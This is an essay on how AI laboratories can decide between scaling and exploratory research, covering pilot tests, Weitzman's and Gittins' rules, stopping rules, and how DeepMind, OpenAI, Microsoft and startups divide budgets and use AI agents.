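A cheap test can make a losing project worth trying. Suppose a laboratory is considering a $20 million project with a 5% chance of paying $200 million. Funding it outright loses $10 million on average. If the laboratory first runs a $1 million pilot that passes 80% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones, and funds the project only if it passes, it gains $4.3 million on average.

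The project is good and passes 4% of the time, and it is bad and passes 9.5% of the time. The laboratory therefore pays the $20 million 13.5% of the time, and the expected result is

−1 + 0.04 × 200 − 0.135 × 20 = 4.3

In general, the value of a pilot is

−k + p × s × (u − c) − (1 − p) × f × c

where k is the pilot's cost, s is the share of good ideas that pass, and f is the share of bad ideas that pass. A perfect pilot would be worth 8.0 here. The table shows how the value falls as the pilot becomes less reliable.

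| Good ideas that pass | 10% of bad ideas pass | 20% pass | 30% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.3 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 0.6 | −1.3 |
| 40% | 0.7 | −1.2 | −3.1 |

The project breaks even when its chance of success is 10%. In the three cases with a negative value, an idea that passes the pilot still has less than a 10% chance of success, so the laboratory shouldn't fund it even after a pass, and running the pilot would waste money.

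Passing bad ideas does more damage here than rejecting good ones, because bad ideas are 19 times as common. Passing another 10% of the bad ideas costs $1.9 million, while rejecting another 10% of the good ones costs $0.9 million. With larger payoffs, rejecting good ideas becomes the more costly error. If success paid more than about $1.6 billion, the laboratory should fund the project without this pilot, because rejecting a fifth of the successes would cost more than the pilot saves. Pilots can also miss methods that work only at scale, so they may be least reliable for some of the most valuable ideas.

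A pilot can also move a project to the front of the queue. Without one, z equals the project's expected net payoff of −10. The shortcut u − c/p doesn't apply because that payoff is negative. With the pilot, the expected cost is 3.7 and the chance of success is 4%, so z is 107.5. Scully and Terenin show that Weitzman's approach still works for independent projects with two stages, as long as the decision-maker recalculates z after each stage. If this project passes its pilot, its z rises to 132.5.

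### Projects with many places to stop

Large projects usually offer several chances to quit. Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, worked out when to continue if the benefit comes only at the end. Let C be the expected cost of finishing, μ the benefit that the team now expects, and σ the standard deviation of that estimate. The team should continue as long as

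C < E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

where Y follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is the average of all draws of Y that are at least μ.

If finishing costs 10 and σ is 5, the team should continue only if it expects a benefit of at least 7.9. If σ is 20, it should continue even if it expects a benefit of −10. A negative benefit means that the finished product would be worse than what already exists, in which case the team would quit before finishing it. Greater uncertainty makes the next stage more attractive because the team can continue if the results are promising and quit if they aren't. The formula assumes that the benefit follows a bell curve, that uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost, and that the team can quit at any moment.

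In *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, Weitzman, Newey and Rabin applied this formula to a proposed US programme for making liquid fuel from coal. Using data from 1980, they calculated that the government should continue development even if it expected the fuel to cost up to $11 a barrel more than oil. They suspected that three or four chances to stop the programme would be about as good as continuous review.

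### Choices that repeat

Weitzman's rule covers a search that ends in one choice, but a laboratory has to choose again every quarter. It can continue with a familiar research direction or try a new one that might give better results for years. The Gittins index extends the reservation value to such repeated choices. An option's index is the smallest guaranteed payoff per period that a decision-maker would accept instead of trying the option, given that she could quit it at any time. In each period she works on the option with the highest index, then updates that option's index to reflect the result.

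Suppose a new direction will pay 1 every quarter with probability p and otherwise nothing, and one quarter's work reveals which. The lead values next quarter's results at a fraction d of this quarter's. Her index for the new direction is

index = p / (1 − (1 − p) × d)

With a 10% chance of success and d at 0.9, the index is 0.53. She should therefore try the new direction unless her current one yields more than 0.53 a quarter, even though the new one yields only 0.1 on average in its first quarter. The index rises to 0.92 if d is 0.99 and falls to 0.18 if d is 0.5, so a laboratory that may lose its funding within a year has much less reason to explore than one that expects to use a discovery for a decade.

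Scully and Terenin prove that following the index is optimal if the options are independent and don't change while nobody is working on them. The second condition often fails in AI, where cheaper chips or a rival's paper can change the prospects of an idea nobody is pursuing.

*Exploit or Explore?* provides some evidence from real laboratories that exploration is worthwhile. It studied how structural biology laboratories divided their resources among projects. In its simulations, the laboratories' output and its citations both fell substantially without exploration. Those laboratories ran a very large number of small, similar projects, so they could learn from results much faster than a laboratory that starts a few large projects a year.

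### Which step to do first

The same reasoning can help a team order the steps within one project. Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, considers projects in which every step must succeed. Researchers often start with the easiest step, then waste that work when a hard one fails. Steinhardt recommends starting with the step that settles the most uncertainty per unit of time. If the team learns that a step has failed only at its end, it should put the steps in descending order of

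(1 − p) / time

where p is the step's chance of success. If failure is equally likely to show up at any moment during a step, the formula becomes

ln(1/p) / time

Suppose the new optimiser needs a week of small tests, which have a 20% chance of success, and three weeks of work on fast software, which has a 95% chance. Testing first takes 1.6 weeks on average, because the tests usually fail and the team can skip the software, while writing the software first takes an average of 3.95 weeks.

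The two formulas can disagree. One of Steinhardt's examples has a 30-minute task with a 90% chance of success and a four-hour task with a 40% chance. The first formula puts the short task first, while the second puts the long one first by a small margin. Steinhardt says that finding the best order under the first assumption quickly becomes intractable, because the team would have to compare every order. But if the steps are independent, sorting by the first formula is enough.

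He also advises looking for evidence that takes little work to get about every step before completing any of them. A team might inspect a few thousand examples before building a full dataset, or replace a difficult component with one that uses the test answers. If the system still performs badly, building the real component won't fix it. When an attempt fails, the team should find out why, because it has usually tested only one of many versions of the idea.

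Steinhardt reports making little progress for over a year before adopting this approach, and then finishing an average of one project every four months. This is one researcher's experience, and Steinhardt says other changes also contributed.

### Results that add up

Weitzman's rule assumes that only the best result counts. This is reasonable when two methods do the same job, as two optimisers do. But many improvements can be used together. When Sanderson and colleagues combined three methods in small models, the total gain was close to the product of the separate gains.

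If the payoffs in the opening example added up, doing both projects would be worth 8 + 3 = 11 in either order. With enough money, the lead should then fund every project with a positive expected payoff, so ranking by expected payoff does no harm. She may also want several winners instead of one. Scully and Terenin show that, if later payoffs count as much as early ones, the index rule is still optimal when the search ends after a fixed number of projects finish.

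Weitzman notes that if projects can bring in benefits before the search ends, it may be best to start with a cheap, safe one, even if its benefits are modest. A company that needs revenue from its next model to pay for research may therefore have to scale first.

### Correlated ideas

Ideas often succeed or fail together because they depend on the same assumption. Suppose the lead has ten exploratory projects like the one in the opening example, each with a 10% chance of being worth 50, and can still fall back on the larger run.

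| How the ten ideas are related | Expected net payoff of the best plan |
|---|---|
| All work or all fail | 10.2 |
| Independent | 22.3 |
| Exactly one works | 39.0 |

If all ten ideas depend on the same assumption, one failure rules out the other nine, so together they are worth no more than one. If exactly one will work, each failure makes the remaining ideas more likely to succeed. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987) notes that basic research is sometimes like this, with one right approach that nobody can identify in advance. The lead should therefore look for ideas that would fail for different reasons, even if some are slightly less likely to work.

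A rival's failure is also informative. Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti cite a 2021 study by Krieger, which found that drug companies were more likely to drop a project after a rival with similar technology left the race. The rival's exit made the race easier to win, but it also suggested that the technology might not work.

*The Staged Pandora's Box* (Vu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proves that when one project's results are informative about others, no rule that scores each project separately is always best. A practical substitute is to recalculate every z after each result. Scully and Terenin report that, in tests from *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024), this approach performed best on two of three benchmark problems and reasonably well on the third. It uses past results but doesn't account for how much could be learned from the next one, so the lead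 should probably move a project up if its result would change her view of several others.

### Losing the fallback

In the opening example, the case for exploring at some point is much stronger than the case for exploring first, which depends heavily on the larger run staying available. If exploring first carries more than a 2.8% chance of losing the larger run, perhaps because the laboratory's chip contract expires, she should scale first. She should still explore afterwards, because scaling and then exploring is worth 10.0, while scaling alone is worth 8.0.

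A fixed budget can also remove the fallback. If the lead has $2 million and no prospect of more, she can't explore and then scale, and the larger run is the better choice. Weitzman's rule gives the right order for a set of projects she has already chosen, but it doesn't determine which projects to include when she can afford only some of them.

The rule also assumes that nobody can use a project's result without testing the project first. A laboratory can break this assumption by putting an untested method straight into a large run. Doval attributes the rule's simplicity to this assumption. Scully and Terenin say that without it, finding the exact best plan is computationally hard.

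### Payoffs that are hard to estimate

Small errors in the odds can greatly change the order of long shots. If the exploratory project's chance of success is 5% instead of 10%, its z falls from 30 to 10, and at 4% it falls to zero.

The problem is worse when payoffs are heavy-tailed, meaning that very rare successes account for much of the total value. Suppose the exploratory project also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying $5 billion. Its expected payoff rises by only $5 million, but its z jumps from $30 million to $3 billion. If the chance is one in ten thousand instead, z is about $35 million. No laboratory has enough comparable projects to tell these odds apart, so a z in the billions mostly reflects a guess about the odds. But if such large payoffs are possible, the lead should keep exploring similar projects after a $50 million success, because a much larger one may still be out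 there.

Auster and Che (2025), in *Pandora's Box Reopened*, study a decision-maker who can't estimate the odds at all and tries to minimise her greatest possible regret. Her worst case is that exactly one option contains a prize and she is unlikely to look there. Adding options can make her less willing to start searching, and if there are enough options with nearly equal costs, she almost never starts. A committee that fears choosing the wrong proposal might likewise fund none of fifty similar ones. In the model, differences in cost or a recommendation about where to start can make searching more attractive, so even a rough ranking may help.

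### Exploring in a race

A race changes which ideas are worth trying, because rivals may already have tested the obvious ones. Suppose an idea has a 10% chance of working, and there is a 60% chance that a rival has secretly tried it. The chance that it works and is still unclaimed is 4%, so an idea that no rival has tried is a better bet even if it has only a 5% chance of working.

*Strategic Exploration* (Liu and Wong, 2023) analyses a race in which two rivals search in secret for the one idea that works, and the first to find it takes the whole prize. The rivals duplicate each other's work and turn to less promising ideas before exhausting the best ones. A rival with less capacity tries as many ideas as the stronger one but explores none of them fully. The model also predicts that competitors will adopt unreliable technologies too early.

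In other models, competition distorts the choice of problem. In *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021), firms put too many resources into high-return areas and tackle good problems too soon. Lemus and Bryan (2017) find that firms race towards easy but less valuable discoveries. Having fewer competitors would not necessarily be better, because in the model in *The road not taken*, reducing the number of firms tends to reduce the variety of approaches as well as duplicated work.

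Delayed results complicate a race further. In *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026), investors whose results arrive late alternate between periods of falling investment and complete pauses. If laboratories behave similarly, a rival that stops spending on an idea may only be waiting for results.

### Results that rivals can copy

If rivals can copy a discovery, the laboratory that paid for it keeps only part of its value. In the opening example, the lead should explore only if she expects her laboratory to keep at least 56% of the $50 million. If it keeps half, the project's z is 5, and she should do only the larger run.

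Copying also gives each laboratory a reason to wait for others to pay for the experiments. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) models this problem and finds that free-riding leads to too little experimentation. Secrecy lets a laboratory keep more of the value of its work, but it slows everyone else. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) finds that very large rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing intermediate breakthroughs, which slows innovation overall.

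Weitzman, Newey and Rabin argued for subsidising synthetic fuel for the same reason, since the first company to build a plant would capture only a fraction of the resulting industry's profits. A small subsidy is sometimes enough to change the decision. If the lead keeps half of a discovery's value, a grant of just over $0.3 million towards the exploratory project's $2 million cost would make exploring first her best plan. This would raise the expected payoff by $2.2 million, counting everyone's gains and all the costs.

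## Dividing the budget and deciding when to stop

Weitzman's rule gives the best order in which to try a set of projects, but someone first has to decide how much of the budget will go to exploratory projects and who will choose them. Some organisations fix a share for exploration or give it to a separate unit. Others rank all their projects centrally, release money in stages, or let outsiders explore and then copy or buy what works. Large laboratories usually combine several of these arrangements.

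### Setting aside a share

A fixed share protects exploration from the drift that March described, because supporters of exploration don't have to win the same argument every quarter. The research lead would also give up less than one might expect by taking hours from her larger run, as the table shows.

| Share of hours for exploration | Increase in the run's final loss | Compute-equivalent gain that would make up for it |
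|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.004 | 1.11 |
| 20% | 0.008 | 1.25 |
| 30% | 0.013 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 0.025 | 2.00 |

Improvements can also help more than one later run. If those runs are all about the same size, and equal falls in loss are worth the same amount, a share s pays for itself when

n × p × ln(g) > −ln(1 − s)

where p is the chance that the share produces a usable improvement, g is that improvement's compute-equivalent gain, and n is the number of later runs that use it. With a 10% share and a gain of 1.5, p has to exceed 26% if one run benefits, but only 6.5% if four do. The lead's 100,000 hours would buy 40 tests the size of the pre-norm comparison. If the ideas were independent and each had a 1% chance of working, at least one would work 33% of the time. (This is slightly generous, since confirming a winner at larger scale would use some of the hours.)

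A fixed share ignores how good the current ideas are. A laboratory will fund weak ideas in a poor year and turn away strong ones in a good year, unless it lets unspent hours carry over.

The best-known public figure for such a split comes from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. He said on the company's podcast in late 2025 that about half of its effort goes to scaling and half to innovation, and that he expects artificial general intelligence to need both. He didn't say whether he meant people, compute or money. The boundary between the halves is also unclear. He told Big Technology that scaling up current methods involves innovation too, and he counted new architectures separately as "blue sky ideas". The innovation half may therefore include much more than exploratory research, or some exploratory research may be counted as scaling.

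Hassabis explained his reasons more clearly than his figure. In an April 2026 interview transcribed by Versolexis, he said that the returns from scaling were still very substantial but somewhat lower than at first, and that laboratories able to invent new algorithms would have a growing advantage. He also credited Google's research groups with about 90% of the breakthroughs behind modern AI, so his argument favours his own laboratory.

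OpenAI protects a share for the opposite purpose. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, an edited interview from April 2026, Pachocki says the company explicitly reserves a large part of its compute for its most scalable methods. He concedes that this isn't always the most efficient use, because the same compute could slightly speed up many smaller projects. But he worries that a laboratory can take on too many projects and neglect what matters most. March described a drift in the other direction, and a laboratory with hundreds of inventive researchers may well need protection from both.

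### Ranking projects centrally

OpenAI decides much of the rest by ranking projects. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) that he and Pachocki review and rank about 300 projects every one to two months. OpenAI had a research staff of about 500 at the time. Chen said everyone learns the priorities from the ranking, and that the hardest decisions are about the projects OpenAI can't fund.

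He also said that OpenAI uses more compute for exploration than for training the models it releases. This agrees with Denain and Wu's estimates, but some of that exploration may be preparation for larger runs.

By June 2026 OpenAI had moved towards fewer, larger bets. Chen told Latent Space, in *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), that he wanted three to five bets from each research organisation. He described three organisations, for pretraining, reinforcement learning, and alignment and post-training, which implies roughly 9 to 15 bets in all. Each gets a large block of compute. Managers also get flexible pools to spend on ideas they believe in, and can adjust the central allocations somewhat.

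Ranking lets a laboratory compare unlike projects and stop duplicated work. Pachocki's criteria are whether the team understands a method, whether it will scale, and whether later work can build on it. All three favour ideas that already have evidence, so a new idea will tend to rank low even if it is valuable. The flexible pools partly correct for this, because a new idea needs support from only one manager. Chen says some ideas that no one in leadership was promoting became core parts of the company's plans after a researcher brought strong evidence for them.

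### AI Frontiers and the separate unit

A separate unit can explore without competing against the next product, but another team then has to build its discoveries into that team's models. Microsoft's AI Frontiers group shows that this can be hard even after a company brings the two sides together.

Microsoft Research founded the group in October 2023. John Langford, one of its organisers, gives his account in *The End of AI Frontiers* (Langford, 2026). After ChatGPT's release, he thought a lone researcher with a clever idea could no longer work fast enough, or build strong enough baselines, to show that the idea deserved a larger investment. The new group, of about 50 people, therefore organised its research more than was usual at Microsoft Research, though a shortage of compute often held it back. Much of its work was on AI agents, while several members in New York worked on new training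 objectives, optimisers and model designs. The group also shared its training code. Langford knew of at least four separate efforts to build such code, which suggests that a company can waste a lot of effort when small teams explore without common tools.

Before the move, Microsoft Research likewise promised in *AI Frontiers*, its own description of the group, to combine "freedom to pursue high-impact ideas" with focused, collaborative work.

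In early September 2026, Microsoft moved the group into Microsoft AI, a much larger division whose leaders had come from the start-up Inflection AI. Langford could see a case for combining the two groups, since each was ahead of the other in some areas. But he says the leaders' core philosophy was scaling, and "aggressively not research". In his view they had good arguments for this, since bigger models do make better predictions and, for a business, the returns from scaling are much more predictable than those from research. But most of the work in an organisation devoted to scaling is collecting and refining data, which was far from what his group did.

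Langford thinks this focus is a mistake because the returns from research are also large. His example is the Full Bandwidth Transformer, a design he helped develop that feeds a model's internal results back into it. He cites experiments by ByteDance which suggest that a variant might match a standard model twice its size. That would roughly halve the cost of training and running a model. He estimates the industry's investments at close to a trillion dollars.

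The paper on his own design supports a smaller saving. According to EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026), it found that billion-parameter models trained on up to 400 billion tokens matched or nearly matched standard models trained on about 50% more. If each token takes the same compute, that saves about a third of the training compute, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed to run a model of a given size. The largest run would have taken about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP by the usual 6ND rule, so the research lead's planned run is roughly 370 times larger. She would want a test at an intermediate size before relying on the result.

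Even so, the method doesn't have to be certain to succeed for Langford's argument to hold. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on training and running models and $100 million on a research group. A discovery that halved the cost of the models for one year would save $5 billion, so the group would pay for itself with a 2% annual chance of making one. If only one in ten of its working discoveries reached the company's models, the group would need a 20% chance.

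Langford says the second condition failed. He couldn't get Microsoft AI to use his innovations or even consider them seriously, so he left. He decided against returning to Microsoft Research because he expected that getting his work used would be even harder from there, and because he no longer trusted that good work would protect a group from reorganisation. He says the other founding leaders seem to have reached a similar conclusion.

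Microsoft's public account is much more positive. EconoTimes reports that the group's page, updated on 14 September, says AI Frontiers has joined Microsoft AI and will continue its research on agents and models there. The update came more than seven weeks before Langford's post, so it isn't a response to his criticism. In *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026), Ali Farhadi, who leads the company's Superintelligence team, describes a long-term mission of self-sufficiency, with Microsoft building its own frontier models. That mission gives Microsoft a good reason to prefer the method with predictable returns, which may explain some of the conflict.

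Langford's post gives one side of a dispute, by a researcher whose own work lost out, but it is fairly good evidence that moving explorers closer to the main model doesn't ensure that anyone will try their ideas. A company could reduce the problem by promising to include any method that passes an agreed test in the next medium-sized run.

### Releasing money in stages

Investors have meanwhile put large sums into new companies, often called neolabs, that do research first and look for products later. 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), a Chinese edition of a report by the investor Leonis Capital, counts $94.3 billion invested in 119 neolabs since 2024. Most have no revenue. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* counts more than 40 companies and $40 billion over three years, so the total depends heavily on the definition and the dates.

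Many of these companies are exploring alternatives to the leading laboratories' methods, but some build frontier models themselves, so the total isn't a measure of spending on exploratory bets. Flapping Airplanes is a clear example of an alternative. Its backer, Sequoia Capital, says the company started from the premise that scale alone is not enough, and is looking for AI that learns from much less data. (Both investors profit if others come to share their enthusiasm.)

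Leonis Capital compares neolabs with biotechnology companies, which also need years of funding before anyone knows whether the science works. Investors in a new drug pay in stages, and they reprice the company after animal studies, each phase of human trials and the regulator's decision. Each stage has a defined measure of success, but neolabs produce few such signals. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation before releasing a product, and Leonis Capital finds that valuations often depend on who founded a company, who has agreed to join, and how keen other investors are.

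Staged funding limits the loss on a bad idea only if each stage tests the idea. An investor in a neolab could use the measures that laboratories apply to their own research. The first payment might cover a comparison with a well-tuned baseline at three sizes. The second might depend on a compute-equivalent gain of at least 1.5 at ten times the largest of those sizes, measured by someone outside the company. The stages should be shorter than in biotechnology, because a useful advance in AI can reach customers within months. But a neolab working on robots or a new kind of hardware may have no baseline, and a strict early test could end the projects that take longest to show results.

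### Copying and buying

A laboratory can also let others pay for exploratory research, which is tempting because leads are short. Fortune (2026) reports that frontier laboratories pay more for each round of training, while cheaper competitors, such as Moonshot with its Kimi models, close the gap at a fraction of the cost. These competitors rely partly on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

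Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A remedy narrows the gap only if it helps the lab with less compute more than it helps the leaders.

Innovation may not pass that test. A shortage of compute pushes a laboratory to try risky ways of saving it, while a rich laboratory has more to lose from a failed run and may keep to proven methods. But testing ideas takes compute, some methods work better at large scale, and richer laboratories can pay more for talent. Epoch AI notes that the modern language model, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from organisations with plenty of compute.

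Copying is quick once a rival has shown that something works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, and several laboratories followed OpenAI's o1 with reasoning models within months. But the copier still has to work out the details and train a model, and the leader moves on in the meantime. Rich laboratories also copy. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they still have to pay for research even though they can copy.

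Distillation helps the follower most. Epoch AI roughly estimates that it can cut the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, with larger savings on narrow tasks. It works less well as the copy gets smaller. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a set of competition maths problems. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on its outputs scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%. Rivals can also limit distillation by keeping their best models private.

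Epoch AI concludes that these methods together probably don't make up for a tenfold gap. It calls the evidence limited, however, and doesn't rule out a breakthrough that would. Of the three, only innovation could put the poorer laboratory ahead. The research lead should therefore copy whatever is already public, since rediscovering it gains her nothing, and spend her exploratory hours on ideas that a richer laboratory is unlikely to try. If she only needs a cheap model that is nearly as good as the best, copying may be enough.

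Buying a discovery would reward the people who took the risk. Wang (2026), in *Put a price on research breakthroughs*, argues that frontier laboratories, neolabs and investors could all gain from pricing breakthroughs. A simple ceiling on what a buyer should pay is

yearly training cost × (1 − 1/g) × years before the method becomes public

where g is again the compute-equivalent gain. A laboratory that spends $1 billion a year on training should pay up to about $670 million for a gain of 1.5 that would stay secret for two years, but only $170 million if it would stay secret for six months. Suppose each attempt costs a neolab $20 million and has a 5% chance of success. It needs $400 million per success to break even, so only the first sale is possible.

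The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that such sales are difficult because a buyer can't judge what an idea is worth before seeing it, and has no need to pay afterwards. To get around this, a neutral party could test the secret method against the buyer's baseline at agreed sizes, under a contract that sets a price for each possible gain. Otherwise, the buyer can hire the researchers or buy the whole company, but would then pay for much more than the idea.

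### Evidence from science funding

Laboratories publish almost no evidence on which arrangement works best. The strongest comparison comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a philanthropy, with scientists who had won early-career prizes and relied on grants from the US National Institutes of Health. The institute supports people for five years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. The NIH grants had shorter review cycles, set goals in advance and were less forgiving of failure.

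Azoulay and colleagues weighted the groups to make them similar and compared how each scientist's output changed. The institute's funding was associated with 39% more publications overall and 96% more in the top 1% by citations. It was also associated with 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than the scientist's least-cited earlier work. Flops rose about as much as total output, while top papers rose much more. The funded scientists also moved into newer topics.

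The institute chose whom to fund, so unmeasured differences in talent or ambition could explain some of the effect. It also gave its scientists more generous support along with their freedom. Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, avoided the selection problem by randomly assigning people to pay schemes in a simulated business. People explored more, and more often found the best strategy, when the scheme tolerated early failure and rewarded later success. The threat of early termination weakened this effect. The game was simple, but the results support the same explanation.

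Funders who give long grants still have to choose whom to fund, and expert panels tend to give unusual proposals lower scores. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a real grant competition at a university and randomly assigned proposals to reviewers, producing 2,130 reviews. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own field. The experiment didn't track which projects succeeded, so the reviewers may have been right that novel ones would fail more often. But a panel that averages its scores will probably fund few novel proposals, even when their possible payoffs are large.

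Discussion can make a panel more cautious still. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (2022), Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues showed reviewers scores that supposedly came from other reviewers. Reviewers lowered their own scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. This is another reason for the lead to collect estimates privately. She could also let several senior researchers each fund one project a year that the others dislike.

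In 2026 the US National Science Foundation launched X-Labs, a $1.5 billion programme for big research bets. *A New Model for Science Funding* (Ruiz, 2026) calls it the first of its kind in the federal government. The programme is too new to have results.

### Writing the stopping rule first

A team can give projects time without wasting its budget on failing ones if it decides, before the work begins, what would make it stop.

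1. Write down the result that the project should reach, when the team will check it, and what it will do after each possible result.
2. Have the proposer and at least two other people privately record the probability of each result.
3. Name a person to make the decision who neither proposed the project nor works on it.
4. At each check, compare the result with the written threshold, and the remaining cost with the remaining expected payoff.
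5. Change a threshold only before seeing the result it applies to, and record the reason.
6. At the end, score the forecasts and write up what the team learned, especially if the project failed.

Scaling projects need such rules as much as exploratory projects do, but the tests differ. The lead might write the following rules for her larger run and for the new optimiser.

| | Larger run | New optimiser |
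|---|---|---|
| Recorded forecast | Final loss of 2.41, with an 80% range of 2.36 to 2.46 | 22% chance of a gain of at least 1.2 at a billion parameters |
| First check | After 100,000 GPU-hours | After 2,500 GPU-hours |
| Continue | Loss is within the expected range for that point in the run | Gain is at least 1.2 at the largest size tested |
| Pause or extend | Loss is above the range at one check | Gain is below 1.2 but has risen at every size |
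| Stop | Loss is above the range at two checks in a row, and nobody can find a cause to fix | Gain is below 1.2 and flat or falling |

To set the expected range for an unfinished run's loss, the lead should use her small models' losses at the same fraction of their own runs. The scaling law predicts the loss of finished runs. A run that is 20% complete still has a high learning rate, so its loss will look too high against that prediction.

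Requiring two bad checks in a row guards against false alarms. If each of ten checks has a 5% chance of looking bad by accident, there is a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, but only about a 2% chance of two in a row. (The second figure is too low if the cause of one bad reading tends to last until the next.)

She also needs a rule for when to stop scaling the method. The second half-million hours of her run cost $1 million and lower the loss by about 0.025, which works out to about $0.4 million for each 0.01. Doubling the run again would cost another $2 million for a slightly smaller improvement, or about $0.8 million for each 0.01. She could decide now to stop once the price of each 0.01 passes $1 million, and put the money into whichever other direction offers a cheaper improvement.

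### Scoring the forecasts

Recorded forecasts also show how far to trust the people who make them. Suppose the lead calculated the Brier score (lower is better) for each of these five forecasts by her team.

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The larger run reaches a loss of 2.43 or lower | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| The same run reaches its target on a coding test | 70% | No | 0.49 |
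| The new optimiser passes | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| A new normalisation method passes | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| A new attention method passes | 10% | No | 0.01 |

The team's average score is 0.214. Two of the five events happened, so forecasting 40% every time would have scored 0.240, slightly worse than the team. The team did better on the exploratory ideas, scoring 0.180 against 0.222 for always forecasting their actual success rate of one in three. On the scaling run it scored 0.265, worse than the 0.250 from saying 50% both times.

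Five forecasts are far too few to judge anyone, and these comparisons use success rates that nobody knew in advance. With several dozen forecasts of each kind, the lead could see whether her team is overconfident about, say, coding scores and, if so, widen its ranges. She should score the two kinds separately, because a team that forecasts many safe scaling runs can get a good average without being able to judge new ideas.

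### Stopping too late and too early

People find it hard to abandon something they have already paid for. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked people to imagine running an airline company and deciding whether to spend $1 million on developing a plane invisible to radar, when a rival had just begun selling a better one. When the company had already spent the other $9 million of a $10 million research budget on the plane, 85% would spend the last million, compared with only 17% when it had spent nothing on the plane.

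When deciding whether to continue a project, its lead should compare the expected payoff with the remaining cost and ignore money already spent. Suppose an exploratory project costs $2 million and might pay $50 million. Ignoring any fallback, it needs at least a 4% chance of success to be worth starting. Once the team has spent $1.5 million, a 1% chance is enough to justify spending the remaining $500,000. If bad results have cut the chance from 10% to 2%, the lead should finish the project, even though a 2% chance would not have justified starting it. If they have cut it to 0.5%, she should stop.

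Teams usually change their criteria for success in small, plausible steps. A team that promised a gain of 1.2 gets 1.1, notices that the method also uses less memory, and asks for more time. Lower memory use may be a real benefit, but it is a new claim, so the team should submit it as a new project with its own forecast and threshold. Otherwise nearly every team will find some way to count its project as a success. Teams have less reason to do this if failure isn't a disgrace. Chen told Latent Space that failed bets at OpenAI still produce valuable write-ups, and the Howard Hughes institute gave scientists whose appointments it didn't renew two more years of reduced funding.

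Strict rules can also end work on ideas that start slowly, such as the long-answer version in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, which had the higher ceiling. The rule in the table's middle row protects such projects by using the trend as well as the current result. But nearly any failing team can say that its idea needs more scale, so the lead should allow only one extension, of a fixed size, and require a new forecast for it. A team that keeps wrongly predicting success at the next size will score poorly on its forecasts.

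## Using AI agents to test more ideas

AI agents change the lead's choice because they cut the cost of staff time much more than the cost of chips. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, such as writing the code for an experiment, running it and reporting the result. With enough agents, the lead could propose and code hundreds of ideas a week. But if she sets aside 10% of her compute for exploration, she still has only 100,000 GPU-hours to test them.

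In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn gave models and 24 human experts the same research tasks, with up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip per attempt. Both the models and the experts described their experiments to a coding agent, which wrote and ran the code. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including salary, which was 32 times as much as the $282 for an attempt by Claude Opus 5.5. Chips accounted for only about $100 of each figure. If the same work needed 2,500 GPU-hours at the study's price of $2.50 an hour, and other costs stayed the same, an expert's attempt would cost about $15,300 and the model's about $6,400. The expert's attempt would then cost only 2.4 times as much.

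Agents therefore greatly reduce the resources needed for tiny pilots, but only somewhat reduce those needed for large tests. The lead's 100,000 hours still cover 40 tests of 2,500 hours each, even if agents write the code. She may be tempted to run thousands of tiny pilots instead, but those can miss methods that work only at scale.

Agents also use compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. The lead pays $2 per GPU-hour, so $2,400 would buy her 1,200 GPU-hours, about half of what one of her larger tests needs. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price for its own models, but a smaller laboratory may have to pay the full price.

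### Tasks with checkable results

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

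Both parts of these figures are uncertain because OpenAI estimated how long a person would have taken and whether the agent succeeded. The figures also cover tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, and that mix may have changed since March. Whole projects are harder than single tasks. If a project consisted of five independent tasks and agents had a 46% chance of completing each, they would finish the project without help about 2% of the time.

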